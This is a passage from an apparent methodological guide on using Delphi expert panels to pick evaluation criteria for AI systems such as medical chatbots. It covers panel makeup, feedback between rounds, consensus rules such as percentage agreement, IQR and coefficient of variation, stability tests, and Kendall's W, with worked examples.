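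On a panel of 12 engineers, four doctors, two ethicists and two patients, a 70% threshold means that 14 people must rate an item as essential. If the other eight all want an item on plain language and no engineer does, it gets 40% and fails. An item that all 12 engineers want needs only two more supporters, so it can pass even if six of the other eight oppose it. The organisers could instead require 70% within every group, but then a single patient could block any item, because the other patient is only 50% of the group. With five patients, it would take two to block an item.

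The groups may also use the scale differently. The handbook reports that patients are more likely than health professionals to rate an outcome as essential, so adding patients to a pooled panel can lengthen the final list.

Another option is to ask the groups different questions. Brookes and colleagues suggest that research methodologists, regulators and industry representatives may not know which outcomes matter most but could help decide how to measure them. For a medical chatbot, patients and doctors could rate how important plain language is, while engineers judge whether a proposed test measures it. This is probably better than pooling, because an engineer's training gives no special insight into what patients need to understand.

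### How many rounds, and when to stop

Fixing the number of rounds in advance lets experts know what they are committing to and prevents the organisers from stopping when the results suit them. Continuing until the panel agrees biases the result, because dissenters get repeated chances to give in or leave, while those who already agree face no further challenge. Stopping once the answers are stable avoids this bias, but the organisers can't tell experts at the start how long the study will take.

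The PRIOR protocol set three rounds and a 70% agreement threshold in advance. The last round was to be a meeting of part of the panel, possibly followed by another survey if the meeting did not reach 70%. Adding a survey only when agreement is missing makes a finding of agreement more likely.

MacLennan, Kirkham and colleagues (2018), in *A randomised trial comparing three Delphi feedback strategies*, planned three rounds on prostate cancer and found them time-consuming. After round one, patients and professionals in each of the panel's three groups already agreed on whether to keep 84% to 91% of the items. They suggest checking the results after each round against thresholds set beforehand to decide whether to run another. A sensible protocol for an AI evaluation would promise two or three rounds and let the organisers skip the third if the answers have stopped changing.

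### What to show between rounds

Organisers can show experts their own earlier rating, the group's average, the full spread of ratings, the averages of separate groups or the written reasons. An average is easy to read but can hide a split between experts, which a bar chart of the ratings would show. According to *Delphi Technique in Health Sciences* (2020), one review of published Delphis found that, of those that described their feedback, 58.3% gave only numbers, 39.6% gave numbers and text, and 2.1% gave only text. In another review, 9% of studies gave no feedback, although feedback is one of the method's defining features.

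Brookes and colleagues tested whose ratings to show participants between rounds. In their Delphis on colorectal cancer surgery, breast reconstruction and oesophageal cancer surgery, patients and health professionals rated items from 1 to 9. Before round two, the organisers randomly assigned each person to see either their own group's average ratings or both groups' averages, shown separately. The breast study showed the percentage who had chosen 7 to 9 instead of a mean. They then compared the items patients would have kept with those professionals would have kept, under a rule that at least 70% must choose 7 to 9 and fewer than 15% choose 1 to 3.

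MacLennan and colleagues used the same rule for 79 items on prostate cancer and added a third option in which people saw a combined summary of both groups. The table shows how often patients and professionals made the same decision about an item after round two.

| Delphi | People in round two | Saw own group only | Saw both groups separately | Saw both groups combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorectal | 164 | 65% | 74% | not tested |
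| Breast | 259 | 82% | 94% | not tested |
| Oesophageal | 252 | 65% | 78% | not tested |
| Prostate | 158 | 92% | 90% | 87% |

In all three Delphis run by Brookes and colleagues, people who saw both groups' ratings ended up agreeing more. They changed their ratings about as often as other participants, but in a different direction. Participants changed their ratings on about half the items whichever feedback they saw, except the oesophageal professionals, who changed over three quarters. The oesophageal comparison is a little uneven, because the 65% covers the 29 items that both groups had rated and the 78% covers 51 items.

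The prostate trial found no meaningful difference. MacLennan and colleagues think this may be because patients and professionals already agreed so closely in round one that feedback could change little. Their trial was also small, with only about 15 health professionals in each arm. Together, the four trials support showing each group's ratings separately when the groups disagree at the start, though the choice probably matters little when they already agree.

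In a Delphi for a register of obesity surgery, Chalmers and colleagues showed some participants the five items in each section that had scored highest in round one, hoping this would help the panel concentrate on the most important. They assigned 272 people to see the top five or not, but only 123 answered the second round, so the trial could have missed a modest effect. The number of items above the 70% threshold rose from 53 to 66 among those who saw the top five, and from 58 to 70 among those who didn't. A later meeting cut the final set to 12. Chalmers and colleagues suspect that participants were so concerned with reaching consensus that they lost sight of prioritising. An evaluator who wants a short list should limit how many items each expert can choose, because a rating scale lets them call everything critical.

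### Learning or conformity

Experts may move towards the group because they have learned something or because they don't want to be the odd one out. Anonymity helps, but Bolger and Wright conclude in *Improving the Delphi process* that some pressure towards consensus remains. They also warn that panelists may treat another person's confidence as a sign of expertise when it only signals status.

Some of the change in answers between rounds doesn't come from the group's influence. Rowe and Wright (1996) asked groups to forecast economic and political events under several Delphi-like procedures, with different kinds of feedback or none. Brookes and colleagues summarise this and later work as showing that simply asking people again improves both accuracy and agreement, and that feedback does too. They cite *Judgment change during Delphi-like procedures* (Rowe, Wright and McColl, 2005) for the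 findings that people with more expertise change their answers less and that people in the minority are more likely to drop out.

If the less expert panelists change their ratings most, that could be healthy, since they may be deferring to people who know more. But the median doesn't show whose ratings produced it, so a panelist who sees only that most people chose 8 can't tell whether that majority is well informed.

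Written reasons provide better evidence. MacLennan and colleagues asked people why they had changed a rating, and 110 of the 146 who had done so replied. Of these, 56 said they had time to reflect and 36 mentioned other people's scores. In *"Vicarious thinking" was a key driver of score change in Delphi surveys* (2020), Fish, MacLennan and colleagues collected reasons from three Delphis whenever a rating crossed a threshold of importance, for example from "important" to "critically important". Of the 2,298 reasons, 482 were about time to reflect and 424 were about vicarious thinking, which means considering the matter from someone else's point of view. People attributed 291 of the 424 to seeing others' scores.

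These answers are hard to classify. A doctor who raises the rating for pain after seeing that patients rate it highly may have learned what patients care about or simply followed them. Self-reports probably also understate conformity, because few people will write that they wanted to fit in.

In an experiment by Meijering and Tobi, which Brookes and colleagues describe, some participants saw only the written reasons, while others also saw the group's statistics. Both groups changed their ratings to a similar degree, but those who saw only reasons agreed less afterwards. Seeing the statistics therefore seems to have increased agreement. This doesn't prove conformity, since a group average is also information, but it means that convergence on a displayed average is weak evidence that the arguments persuaded anyone.

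To help distinguish learning from conformity, organisers can show the reasons for high and low ratings before the numbers, and ask anyone who changes a rating to explain why. An explanation like "I hadn't considered that a chatbot could hedge every answer" suggests learning, while "Most people gave it an 8" suggests conformity. With a large panel, organisers could also withhold the group's figures from a random portion of members and see how far their ratings converge anyway.

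### Dropping, locking and rewording items

Dropping failed items after round one shortens the questionnaire. Brookes and colleagues set a looser threshold for this round, 50% rating an item 7 to 9 instead of the final 70%, and dropped an item only if both patients and professionals rejected it. This cut the colorectal list from 93 items to 46. In the oesophageal Delphi, however, people who saw only their own group's ratings also received only the items their group had kept. Patients received 44 items and professionals 36, so neither group could reconsider the items it had rejected.

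MacLennan and colleagues kept every item, as did Chalmers and colleagues. In the obesity surgery study, 13 items that fell below the 70% threshold in round one passed it in round two among people who received the standard instructions. Dropping every item below 70% after round one would have lost those 13, and locking in every item above it would have kept one that later fell below. Keeping every item is safer where experts can manage a long questionnaire, and a lenient first cut is the next best choice.

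Organisers need to decide when a reworded item counts as a new one. The *Clinical Practice Guideline for the Management of Non-chemotherapeutic Extravasation* (2026), which concerns drugs that leak out of a vein, put newly proposed topics to a vote in the next round, while its organisers made editorial changes themselves and informed the panel. This is efficient, but it leaves the organisers to judge whether a change is merely editorial. Any change that could alter a test result, such as replacing "usually" with "always", should go back to the panel.

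### Letting a language model revise the statements

In *A Controlled Comparison of Human and AI-Assisted Automated Revision of Delphi Statements* (2026), Nello, Tedone and colleagues randomly divided 50 experts into two groups of 25. Both groups rated the same 28 statements about RNA-based medicines, and a statement passed if at least 75% agreed or strongly agreed. In one group, human reviewers rewrote the failed statements. In the other, language-model programs read the panel's comments, picked out any references, summarised the supporting documents, retrieved relevant passages and then drafted a new version with a log of the changes. Two researchers checked each of these drafts before the experts saw it.

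| | Human revision | AI-assisted revision |
|---|---|---|
| Passed in round one | 20 of 28 | 13 of 28 |
| Passed in round two | 26 of 28 | 24 of 28 |
| Failed statements that later passed | 6 of 8 (75%) | 11 of 15 (73%) |

The AI pipeline rescued more failed statements only because more had failed. The proportions rescued were almost identical, although Nello and colleagues conclude that the pipeline's was greater. They did not measure time or cost, so they have no data to support the abstract's claim that the pipeline substantially reduced manual work.

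The study also had no group that voted again on unrevised statements. Items in the obesity surgery Delphi gained support without any rewording, so some of these statements might have passed anyway. Others passed narrowly. Agreement with one AI-revised statement on safety monitoring rose from 7 of 16 respondents to 12 of 16, exactly 75%.

Counting rescued statements is also a doubtful way to judge a revision, because adding "where appropriate" makes almost any statement easier to accept. Nello and colleagues report that panelists rejected none of the AI revisions as inaccurate and that only four comments led to small edits. They don't report whether the revised statements were as strong as the originals. The change log could help here if organisers showed it to the panel along with the new wording.

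The largest difference between the two groups appeared before anyone revised the statements. Two random halves of one pool of experts read identical statements, and one half approved 20 while the other approved 13. Nello and colleagues attribute this gap to more critical panelists in the AI group. For someone choosing evaluation criteria, the gap matters more than whether a human or an AI edits the statements.

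### What the protocol and the report must contain

ACCORD is a 35-item checklist for reporting any consensus method, and CREDES has 16 items on conducting and reporting Delphi studies. DELPHISTAR, a third guideline published in 2024, covers Delphis in the health and social sciences. The table below shows which of the main ACCORD and CREDES requirements, as Ramadurai and colleagues list them, belong in the protocol and which belong in the final report.

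| Subject | Settle in the protocol | State in the report |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Why a Delphi suits the question better than other methods | Limitations, and how the results compare with existing research |
| Items | How the team will search the evidence and pilot the questionnaire | Every item that the team changed or removed |
| Panel | Entry criteria, reasons for the panel's size, who selects the experts | Who answered each round, with response rates |
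| Rounds | Questions, answer options, feedback and anonymity | Dates, the results of each round and any departure from the protocol |
| Consensus | The definition, and whether agreed items return in later rounds | Items without consensus as well as those with it |
| Interests | Whether the steering committee will take part in the panel's decisions | Funding, the funder's role and conflicts of interest |

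Under CREDES, an independent researcher should coordinate the study if the organisers have a conflict of interest. This matters for an AI developer that convenes a panel to choose the criteria for testing its own product.

ACCORD also has an item on how the organisers processed the responses. That item should cover any use of a language model to summarise comments. Organisers should name the model and version, and keep the original comments so that others can check the summary.

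Under ACCORD, a report should name the registration platform and give a link, or state that the team did not register the study. If the team registered its protocol before round one, readers can compare it with the report to see whether the consensus rule changed after the ratings came in.

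## Deciding whether the panel agrees on an item

A consensus rule turns a set of ratings into a yes or a no. "Consensus" can mean that the experts support an item or that they agree with one another, as Shang points out. If all 15 members of a panel rate a criterion 1 out of 5, they agree perfectly, but none of them supports it. Organisers who are choosing evaluation criteria need to know both, but most of the common rules measure one better than the other.

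### Four common rules

*Percentage agreement* is the share of the panel whose ratings fall in a chosen part of the scale. On a scale from 1 to 5, with m experts, it is usually

agreement = 100% × (number of ratings of 4 or 5) ÷ m

Of the 287 health studies reviewed in *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus*, 81% used some form of this rule. The most common thresholds were 70% (87 studies), 80% (67) and 75% (49). In 45% of the studies, two neighbouring points, such as 4 and 5, were counted together. Another 14% counted only one point, and in 12% readers couldn't tell which points counted. If eight experts rate an item 4 and seven rate it 5, agreement is 100% when both points count and 47% when only 5 counts.

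In a small panel, some of these thresholds require the same number of supporters. With 15 experts, 11 supporters make 73% and 12 make 80%, so thresholds of 75% and "at least 80%" both require 12. "More than 80%" requires 13.

The *median with interquartile range* combines the middle rating with the spread of the middle half:

IQR = upper quartile − lower quartile

According to Shang, organisers typically count an IQR of up to 1 on a four- or five-point scale, or up to 2 on a ten-point scale, as agreement. Shang prefers the IQR to the mean and standard deviation because Likert ratings are ordinal. A 5 is higher than a 4, but the step from 4 to 5 may not be as large as the step from 1 to 2, and a mean treats the steps as equal.

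Many Chinese studies that build index systems use the *mean with the coefficient of variation* instead. The coefficient of variation (CV) is the standard deviation (SD) as a fraction of the mean:

SD = √( sum of (rating − mean)² ÷ (m − 1) )

CV = SD ÷ mean

*Development of evaluation index system for functional ability of older patients* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) used a typical agreement rule for a set of criteria on recovery from stroke. An indicator stayed if its mean was at least 3.5, its coefficient of variation (CV) was at most 0.25 and more than 70% of the experts recognised it.

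The *median-distance rule* uses the share of experts close to the middle rating:

share = 100% × (number of ratings within one point of the median) ÷ m

The 272-expert risk study required at least 90%. The rule measures only whether experts agree with one another.

Kendall's W describes how similarly the experts order the whole list, so it can't decide the fate of a single item.

Some organisers also limit how many panellists can oppose an item. *Vietnamese Consensus on the Structure and Content of Asthma Action Plan* required more than 80% of participants to agree or strongly agree, and fewer than 10% to strongly disagree. *An Instrument to Measure Maturity of Integrated Care* used a nine-point scale and required more than 75% of ratings to fall in the same band as the median (1–3, 4–6 or 7–9), and fewer than 15% to fall between 1 and 3.

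Adding a condition to a consensus rule doesn't always make the rule stricter. The protocol *Towards a standardised definition of full-time culture* requires at least 80% of ratings to be 4 or 5 and the median to be at least 4. The second condition is redundant, because the median is always at least 4 when more than half the ratings are 4 or 5.

### One split item through every rule

Suppose 15 experts rate the criterion "The chatbot asks a follow-up question before giving advice". Ten experts give it a 5 and the other five give it a 3. The mean is (10 × 5 + 5 × 3) ÷ 15 = 4.33. The squared distances from the mean add up to 13.33, so the SD is √(13.33 ÷ 14) = 0.98 and the CV is 0.98 ÷ 4.33 = 0.23. The median is 5. The lower quartile, taken as the median of the lowest seven ratings, is 3. The upper quartile is 5, so the IQR is 2.

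The table uses invented ratings to compare this item with two others that the same panel might rate. For "The chatbot replies within two seconds", eight experts choose 4 and seven choose 3. For "The chatbot refuses to give a diagnosis", twelve choose 5, and three choose 1 because they think that refusing can harm patients.

| Rule | Follow-up question (ten 5s, five 3s) | Fast reply (eight 4s, seven 3s) | No diagnosis (twelve 5s, three 1s) |
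|---|---|---|---|
| At least 75% rate it 4 or 5 | Fails: 67% | Fails: 53% | Passes: 80% |
| Median at least 4, IQR at most 1 | Fails: 5 and 2 | Passes: 4 and 1 | Passes: 5 and 0 |
| Mean at least 3.5, CV under 0.25 | Passes: 4.33 and 0.23 | Passes: 3.53 and 0.15 | Fails: 4.20 and 0.39 |
| At least 90% within one point of the median | Fails: 67% | Passes: 100% | Fails: 80% |

Each rule gives a different set of verdicts on the three items. The fast reply passes every rule except percentage agreement because the experts' ratings are close together, although almost half of the experts are neutral. The refusal to diagnose passes the percentage rule even though a fifth of the panel rejects it outright.

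The refusal item also has an IQR of 0, the best possible score for agreement, because the IQR ignores the lowest quarter of the ratings. If one more expert switched from 5 to 1, the lower quartile would drop to 1 and the IQR would jump to 4. A spreadsheet that interpolates between neighbouring ratings would give an IQR of 2. An organiser who uses the IQR therefore has to state the quartile method as well as the threshold.

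An organiser could reasonably include the follow-up item, since two thirds of the panel consider it very important and nobody opposes it. But the CV rule alone would hide the split. If "recognition" means a rating of 4 or 5, the item fails Zhang and colleagues' third condition, because 67% is below the 70% threshold.

The mean is even less informative. Ten ratings of 4 and five of 5 also average 4.33, but in that case everyone supports the item. The SD is 0.49 there and 0.98 in the split case. If a study publishes only means and CVs, readers can multiply the two to get the SD.

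### Why the CV suits rating scales badly

The CV works well for quantities with a true zero, such as weight. The CV of a group's weights is the same in kilograms as in pounds, because changing the unit multiplies the mean and the SD by the same number. A rating scale has no true zero, and numbering its lowest point 1 is an arbitrary choice.

An item's CV depends on how the organisers number the scale, even when the experts' answers are the same. An item with a mean of 4 and an SD of 1 on a scale from 1 to 5 has a CV of 0.25. If the organisers code the same answers from 0 to 4, the mean falls to 3, the SD stays at 1 and the CV rises to 0.33. The follow-up item's CV would rise from 0.23 to 0.29, and the item would fail. If the organisers numbered the scale in reverse, with 1 for "very important", the follow-up item would have a mean of 1.67 and a CV of 0.59.

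The CV also depends on how highly the panel rates an item. If ten experts rated an item 1 and five rated it 3, the mirror image of the follow-up item, the SD would still be 0.98, but the CV would be 0.59 instead of 0.23. Zhang and colleagues treat the CV as a measure of coordination among the experts and a basis for deleting indicators. By that measure, the panel would seem much less coordinated about an unimportant item than about an important one, even when the experts are equally far apart on both.

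The mean threshold would remove the mirror item anyway, so the worst cases do little harm, but the bias still affects items that pass it. A CV limit of 0.25 allows an SD of up to a quarter of the mean, which is 0.88 for an item with a mean of 3.5 and 1.13 for one with a mean of 4.5. The higher-rated item can therefore have almost 30% more spread. With 15 experts, no item with a mean of 4.6 or more can exceed the CV limit.

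Organisers also use the same limit on other scales. In *An evaluation index system for regional mobile SARS-CoV-2 virus nucleic acid testing*, experts rated each index from 1 to 10 for importance, operability and sensitivity. An index needed a mean of at least 7 and a CV below 0.25 on all three. This scale has no midpoint, so the five neutral experts in the follow-up example would have to choose between 5 and 6. If the ten supporters choose 10, the item passes with a CV of 0.23 when the neutral experts choose 6, but fails with a CV of 0.29 when they choose 5.

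Published data show a milder version of the problem. A table in *An exploration of the use of simple statistics to measure consensus* follows one item through three rounds. The SD of its importance ratings fell by two thirds, from 1.78 to 0.60. The mean also fell, from 3.33 to 2.00, so the CV fell by only 44%, from 0.53 to 0.30, and understates the convergence.

In the table of invented items, the CV is useful only for revealing the three experts who reject the refusal to diagnose. The SD, 1.66 for that item, would also reveal them, and it doesn't depend on where the scale's numbering starts. An organiser who wants a measure of spread should use the SD or the IQR, and test separately whether the panel supports the item.

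### The scale can decide the result

Even a simple percentage of agreement depends on the rating scale. In *Comparison of different rating scales for the use in Delphi studies*, Lange, Kopkow and colleagues (2020) asked patients awaiting a knee replacement at five German hospitals to rate each of 19 treatment goals, such as less pain or more strength, on all three of these scales. The three-point scale offered "main goal", "secondary goal" and "no goal". The five-point scale ran from "very important" to "this does not apply to me", and the nine-point scale grouped its numbers into three labelled bands. Lange and colleagues counted "main goal", "very important" and ratings of 7 to 9 as support.

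They analysed the 87 patients who completed two surveys. The table shows how many of the 19 goals reached each threshold in the first.

| Threshold | Three-point scale | Five-point scale | Nine-point scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 16 | 14 | 18 |
| 70% | 15 | 9 | 16 |
| 75% | 14 | 6 | 15 |
| 80% | 11 | 1 | 15 |
| 90% | 4 | 0 | 11 |

With a 75% threshold for consensus, the same people agreed on 6 goals or on 15, depending on the rating scale. Strength, for example, had 79% support on the three-point scale, 61% on the five-point scale and 93% on the nine-point scale.

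Part of this gap arises because Lange and colleagues counted only the top answer on the five-point scale as agreement, whereas many Delphi organisers count the top two. Including "somewhat important" would have raised the five-point figures, so the study doesn't show that five-point scales are inherently stricter. Its results show that "75% agreement" has no fixed meaning until the organisers state the scale, its labels and the answers that count.

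The patients were not experts, and they also saw all three scales in one questionnaire, which may have influenced their answers. Lange and colleagues planned the sample size to test the scales' reliability and describe the comparison of consensus as exploratory. Still, a larger sample would be unlikely to eliminate the difference between 6 and 15.

For an AI evaluation, the easiest way to avoid ambiguous ratings is to give panellists answers that match the decision. If the organisers need to know whether a criterion must be in the test, they can offer "must include", "could include" and "leave out", so that nobody has to decide afterwards whether a rating of 6 out of 9 counts as support.

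### What fixing the rule in advance prevents

In *Defining consensus*, Diamond, Grant and colleagues (2014) examined a random sample of 100 Delphi studies published between 2000 and 2009. Of these, 98 claimed to assess consensus, 72 defined it, and 64 did so in advance. The most common definition was percentage agreement, used in 25 studies with a median threshold of 75%. *Delphi Technique in Health Sciences* reports that the sample contained 11 different statistical definitions and that another review found thresholds from 20% to 100%.

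More recent reports are less clear about timing. In *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus*, 36% of the 287 studies stated that they had fixed the definition beforehand, 3% had chosen it afterwards and 61% didn't make the timing clear. Some of the 61% probably fixed it in advance, but readers can't check.

The follow-up item shows how organisers could use that freedom. Once they have seen the ratings, they can include the item by citing its mean and CV, or exclude it by citing its IQR, and either choice looks like standard practice. They could also set the threshold at two thirds. Organisers could do all this in good faith, because people who believe in a criterion can easily persuade themselves that the rule it passes is the sensible one.

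As Shang reports, *Lack of preregistered analysis plans allows unacceptable data mining* (Grant, Booth and Khodyakov, 2018) applied several common definitions of consensus, at different levels of strictness, to data from published Delphi studies. The share of items that reached consensus ranged from 0% to 84%, depending on the definition. Organisers who choose a definition after the vote can therefore largely determine how many items reach consensus.

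The names for levels of agreement also vary. *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus* offers two existing schemes as models. In one, 70% is "high" consensus, 60% "moderate" and 50% "low". In the other, 95% is "strong consensus", 75% "consensus" and 50% "majority agreement". An item with 72% support therefore has "high" consensus in the first scheme but only "majority agreement" in the second.

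Organisers who define consensus as 75% agreement also need to state which ratings count, whether missing and "unsure" answers stay in the denominator, whether a result exactly on the threshold passes, and what happens to an item that the panel neither accepts nor rejects. *Assessing Intellectual Disability in Culturally and Linguistically Diverse Adults*, a British Delphi with a small panel, had an unusually complete rule. Statements with at least 85% agreement passed, and those with 70% to 85% were rated again in the third round. The organisers reported the rest as divergent opinion instead of dropping them.

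Registration also lets outsiders find mistakes. In *Guidance List for repOrting Bibliometric AnaLyses (GLOBAL)*, Ng, Liu and colleagues (2026) wrote a checklist for statistical studies of publications and citations. They registered the protocol, set an 80% threshold for both including and excluding items, and published the anonymised votes. They describe a nine-point scale that runs from "essential" (1–3) to "non-essential" (7–9), but an item qualifies for inclusion if 80% of ratings are between 7 and 9. As written, the rule would include the items that experts considered non-essential. This is presumably a slip in the description, and readers can check it against the published votes.

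A consensus threshold fixed in advance can still be a poor one, and organisers often borrow theirs because others have used it. *Global expert consensus on the importance of secondary stroke prevention* adopted 75% because Diamond and colleagues' review of 100 Delphi studies had found it to be the median. That median describes common practice and is no evidence that 75% separates good items from bad ones. Organisers of an AI evaluation should ask whether it is worse to leave out a needed item or to include an unnecessary one. If leaving out a test for dangerous medical advice is worse than running an unnecessary test, a threshold of 60% with a limit on opposition may serve better than 80%.

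Organisers also have to decide whether to tell the panel the consensus threshold. *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus* describes an experiment by Barrios and colleagues on how the reported level of agreement affects answers. Participants were more likely to move towards the group when the feedback showed more than 75% agreement than when it showed less. Below 75%, there were signs that some deliberately went against the group. An expert who knows that an item has 73% agreement and needs 75% has a reason to vote tactically. Organisers can publish the consensus rule in the protocol but leave the threshold out of the feedback.

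### Stability between rounds

Stability is separate from agreement. The ten-to-five split on the follow-up item is stable if the panelists vote the same way in the next round, even though they disagree with each other. When support jumps from six panelists to 12, the panel may have reached agreement, but the jump may still reverse.

Few organisers wait for stable answers. Of the 287 health studies, 9% stopped when the answers became stable, 30% stopped after a set number of rounds and 23% stopped when they reached consensus. Nearly half didn't make clear why they stopped. Ng and colleagues couldn't test the stability of the 24 of 32 items that passed in their first round, because nobody rated them again.

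People change their answers even when they learn nothing new. When Lange and colleagues repeated their survey after two days to two weeks, without giving feedback, 12% of ratings changed on the three-point scale, 25% on the five-point scale and 32% on the nine-point scale. When they merged the nine-point ratings into three bands, only 9% changed, so most of the changes on that scale were within the same band.

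If experts changed their ratings as often as these patients did, almost four of 15 ratings on a five-point scale would differ the second time for no particular reason. That is enough to change a verdict. If two of the five neutral experts on the follow-up item moved from 3 to 4, agreement would rise from 67% to 80% and the IQR would fall from 2 to 1, so the item would pass two rules it had failed. Experts may well be steadier than patients rating their hopes for an operation, but organisers rarely measure this.

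Several statistics are meant to measure the stability of answers between rounds. The chi-squared test compares how many experts gave each answer in two rounds and estimates how often chance alone would produce a difference that large. In *Initial validity and reliability testing of the SGBA-5*, a study of a new measurement scale, an item needed 75% of ratings at 4 or 5 and a chi-squared test showing stability after at least three rounds.

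A non-significant result is weak evidence of stability in a small panel. If support for an item rises from 10 of 15 experts (67%) to 13 of 15 (87%), the test gives a p-value of about 0.2, so an organiser using the usual 0.05 limit would call the item stable. The test also treats the two rounds as separate groups, although the same experts answered both. Shang also notes that it tests whether the answers are independent of the round, which is not the same as stability.

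The Wilcoxon signed-rank test compares each expert's two answers and tests whether the changes tend in one direction. It can miss changes that cancel out. If five of the ten supporters of the follow-up item dropped to 3 while all five neutral experts rose to 5, there would still be ten 5s and five 3s, and both tests would indicate no change even though ten of the 15 experts had changed their minds.

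Another method compares the CV in successive rounds. The SGBA-5 organisers planned to stop if the CV changed by less than 0.15, which they would treat as a stable lack of agreement. This margin is wide, because many studies allow a CV of only 0.25. If three of the neutral experts on the follow-up item moved to 4 and the other two moved to 5, the whole panel would support the item. The CV would fall from 0.23 to 0.09, a change of only 0.14, so the item would count as stable.

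The share of experts who gave the same rating twice is easier to understand and catches the cancelling changes. Organisers can calculate it for every item:

stability = 100% × (number of experts whose rating did not change) ÷ (number who rated the item in both rounds)

Organisers should report the change in the standard deviation of the ratings alongside the change in percentage agreement, because a panel can be stable on one measure and not on the other. In *An exploration of the use of simple statistics to measure consensus*, 84% of the panel agreed with the item in round one, and 100% did in rounds two and three. But the standard deviation of the importance ratings fell from 1.03 to 0.60 between rounds two and three, so the experts were still changing their minds about how much the item mattered. An organiser who only needed to decide whether to include the item could have stopped after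 round two, but had reason to continue if they also needed to weight it.

### Nine measures in a simulated Delphi

Birko, Dove and Özdemir (2015), in *Evaluation of Nine Consensus Indices in Delphi Foresight Research*, simulated three-round Delphis to see how much each measure of consensus depends on the study's design. Simulation makes it possible to rerun a panel with more members or more compliant ones, which can't be done with a real panel.

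Each simulated expert began by giving every question a random rating from 1 to 10. The program then found the three-point band with the most ratings, along with any other band nearly as popular. In the next round, each expert moved towards the average of the nearest popular band according to a conformity index between 0 and 1:

new rating = conformity × band average + (1 − conformity) × old rating

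The program rounded the result to a whole number. For example, an expert who had chosen 4 and was near a band averaging 8 would stay at 4 if conformity was 0, move to 6 if it was 0.5 and to 8 if it was 1. The standard set-up had 12 questions, 20 experts and a conformity of 0.5. Birko and colleagues varied one of these at a time, ran each version 1,000 times and took the median result. A measure's dependence is the difference between its highest and lowest medians, on a scale from 0 to 1.

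Varying the number of questions from 6 to 40 had little effect, never changing a measure by more than 0.025. The table shows the effect of the other two factors.

| Measure | What it counts | Dependence on panel size (6 to 50) | Dependence on conformity (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fleiss' kappa | Matching ratings, corrected for chance | 0.021 | 0.504 |
| Conger's kappa | The same, with another estimate of chance | 0.016 | 0.501 |
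| Pairwise agreement | Pairs of experts with the same rating | 0.015 | 0.480 |
| Mode | Experts who chose the most popular rating | 0.116 | 0.429 |
| Clustered pairwise agreement | Pairs of experts in the same popular band | 0.072 | 0.268 |
| De Moivre index | Questions with a unanimous rating | 0.000 | 0.250 |
| Clustered mode | Experts in the most popular band | 0.130 | 0.200 |
| Pairwise agreement at the extremes | Pairs both at 1–3 or both at 8–10 | 0.021 | 0.087 |
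| Interquartile range | Spread of the middle half, divided by 9 | 0.396 | 0.083 |

A consensus statistic shouldn't change just because more people hold the same mix of opinions, so a high figure in the panel-size column is a defect. The IQR depends most on panel size. Its figure of 0.396 amounts to 3.6 points on the ten-point scale, where the usual limit is 2, so the size of the panel could decide whether an item passes. The clustered mode, the nearest equivalent to counting ratings of 7 to 9, varied by 13 percentage points with panel size.

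The conformity column is harder to interpret. Birko and colleagues write that a change in conformity should ideally show up in the measure, since experts who move towards one another end up closer together. The low figure for the IQR may therefore mean that it misses real convergence. Pairwise agreement barely depends on panel size, responds strongly to conformity, and is easy to calculate. In the follow-up item, both experts chose 5 in 45 pairs and both chose 3 in 10 pairs, so 55 of the 105 possible pairs matched, or 52%. The kappa statistics show a similar pattern, but statisticians dispute how the statistics correct for chance, and kappa can be low even when nearly everyone agrees.

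The simulation gave its experts no knowledge and no arguments. Two random ratings on a ten-point scale match about 10% of the time, so a dependence of 0.48 suggests that conformity alone can raise pairwise agreement to nearly 60%. None of the nine measures can distinguish such a panel from one whose members persuaded each other.

The simulation probably exaggerates how far a real panel would move. Its experts' first answers were spread evenly over the scale, whereas in Lange and colleagues' study about two thirds or more of the ratings were in the top category from the start. Birko and colleagues also left out written reasons, which they acknowledge are important in real panels, and did not test the CV. The exact figures therefore apply only to panels like the simulated ones. The ranking is still a reason to be cautious about an IQR from a small panel, and to publish the number of experts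 who chose each rating in each round. From those counts, a reader can calculate every measure in the table except Conger's kappa, which requires each expert's answers.

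## Kendall's W: what it measures and what its p-value means

Kendall's W, also called the coefficient of concordance, measures how similarly the experts rank the whole list. It is 0 when every item has the same total rank and 1 when every expert gives the same ranking. Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith published the statistic in *The problem of m rankings* (1939).

A p-value below 0.05 for W is much weaker evidence of expert agreement than it looks. Many studies that build index systems report W after each round, usually with such a p-value, as evidence that their experts agree.

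### Working out W by hand

Suppose five experts rank four qualities of a chatbot, giving 1 to the most important. The rankings are invented.

| Expert | Accuracy | Privacy | Tone | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| D | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| E | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Rank sum | 7 | 9 | 16 | 18 |

If the experts had no common view, the four rank sums would be close together. Each expert hands out 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10 ranks, so the sums add up to 50 and average 12.5. S is the sum of their squared distances from that average:

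S = 5.5² + 3.5² + 3.5² + 5.5² = 85

W is S divided by the largest value S could have. If the five experts agreed completely, the rank sums would be 5, 10, 15 and 20, and S would be 125. Here, W is 85 ÷ 125 = 0.68.

With m experts and k items, unanimous rank sums are m, 2m, 3m and so on up to km, and their squared distances from the average add up to m²(k³ − k) ÷ 12. Dividing S by this gives the usual formula:

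W = 12S ÷ (m²(k³ − k))

In the example, that is 12 × 85 ÷ (25 × 60) = 0.68 again.

### The average correlation and the chance level

A W of 0.68 is hard to interpret alone because W depends on the size of the panel. It is easier to understand as the average rank correlation between two experts. Spearman's rank correlation is 1 if two experts give the same order, −1 if their orders are exactly opposite, and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. The conversion is:

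average correlation = (mW − 1) ÷ (m − 1)

For the five experts, the average correlation between pairs is (5 × 0.68 − 1) ÷ 4 = 0.60. Averaging the ten pairwise correlations directly gives the same result. Among those ten, experts A and B have a correlation of 0.8 because they differ only in the order of tone and speed, and D and E have a correlation of 0.

A panel of m experts who rank items independently and at random has an expected W of 1/m, rather than zero, however many items there are. W divides the variance of the panel's rank sums by the variance a unanimous panel would produce. Random ranks partly cancel out when summed, so their variance grows in proportion to m, while the variance for a unanimous panel grows in proportion to m².

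Five experts ranking at random will average a W of 0.20, which corresponds to an average correlation of zero between their rankings. For two experts, the chance level is 0.5. With 20 experts, a W of 0.20 corresponds to an average correlation of 0.16, which is weak but positive.

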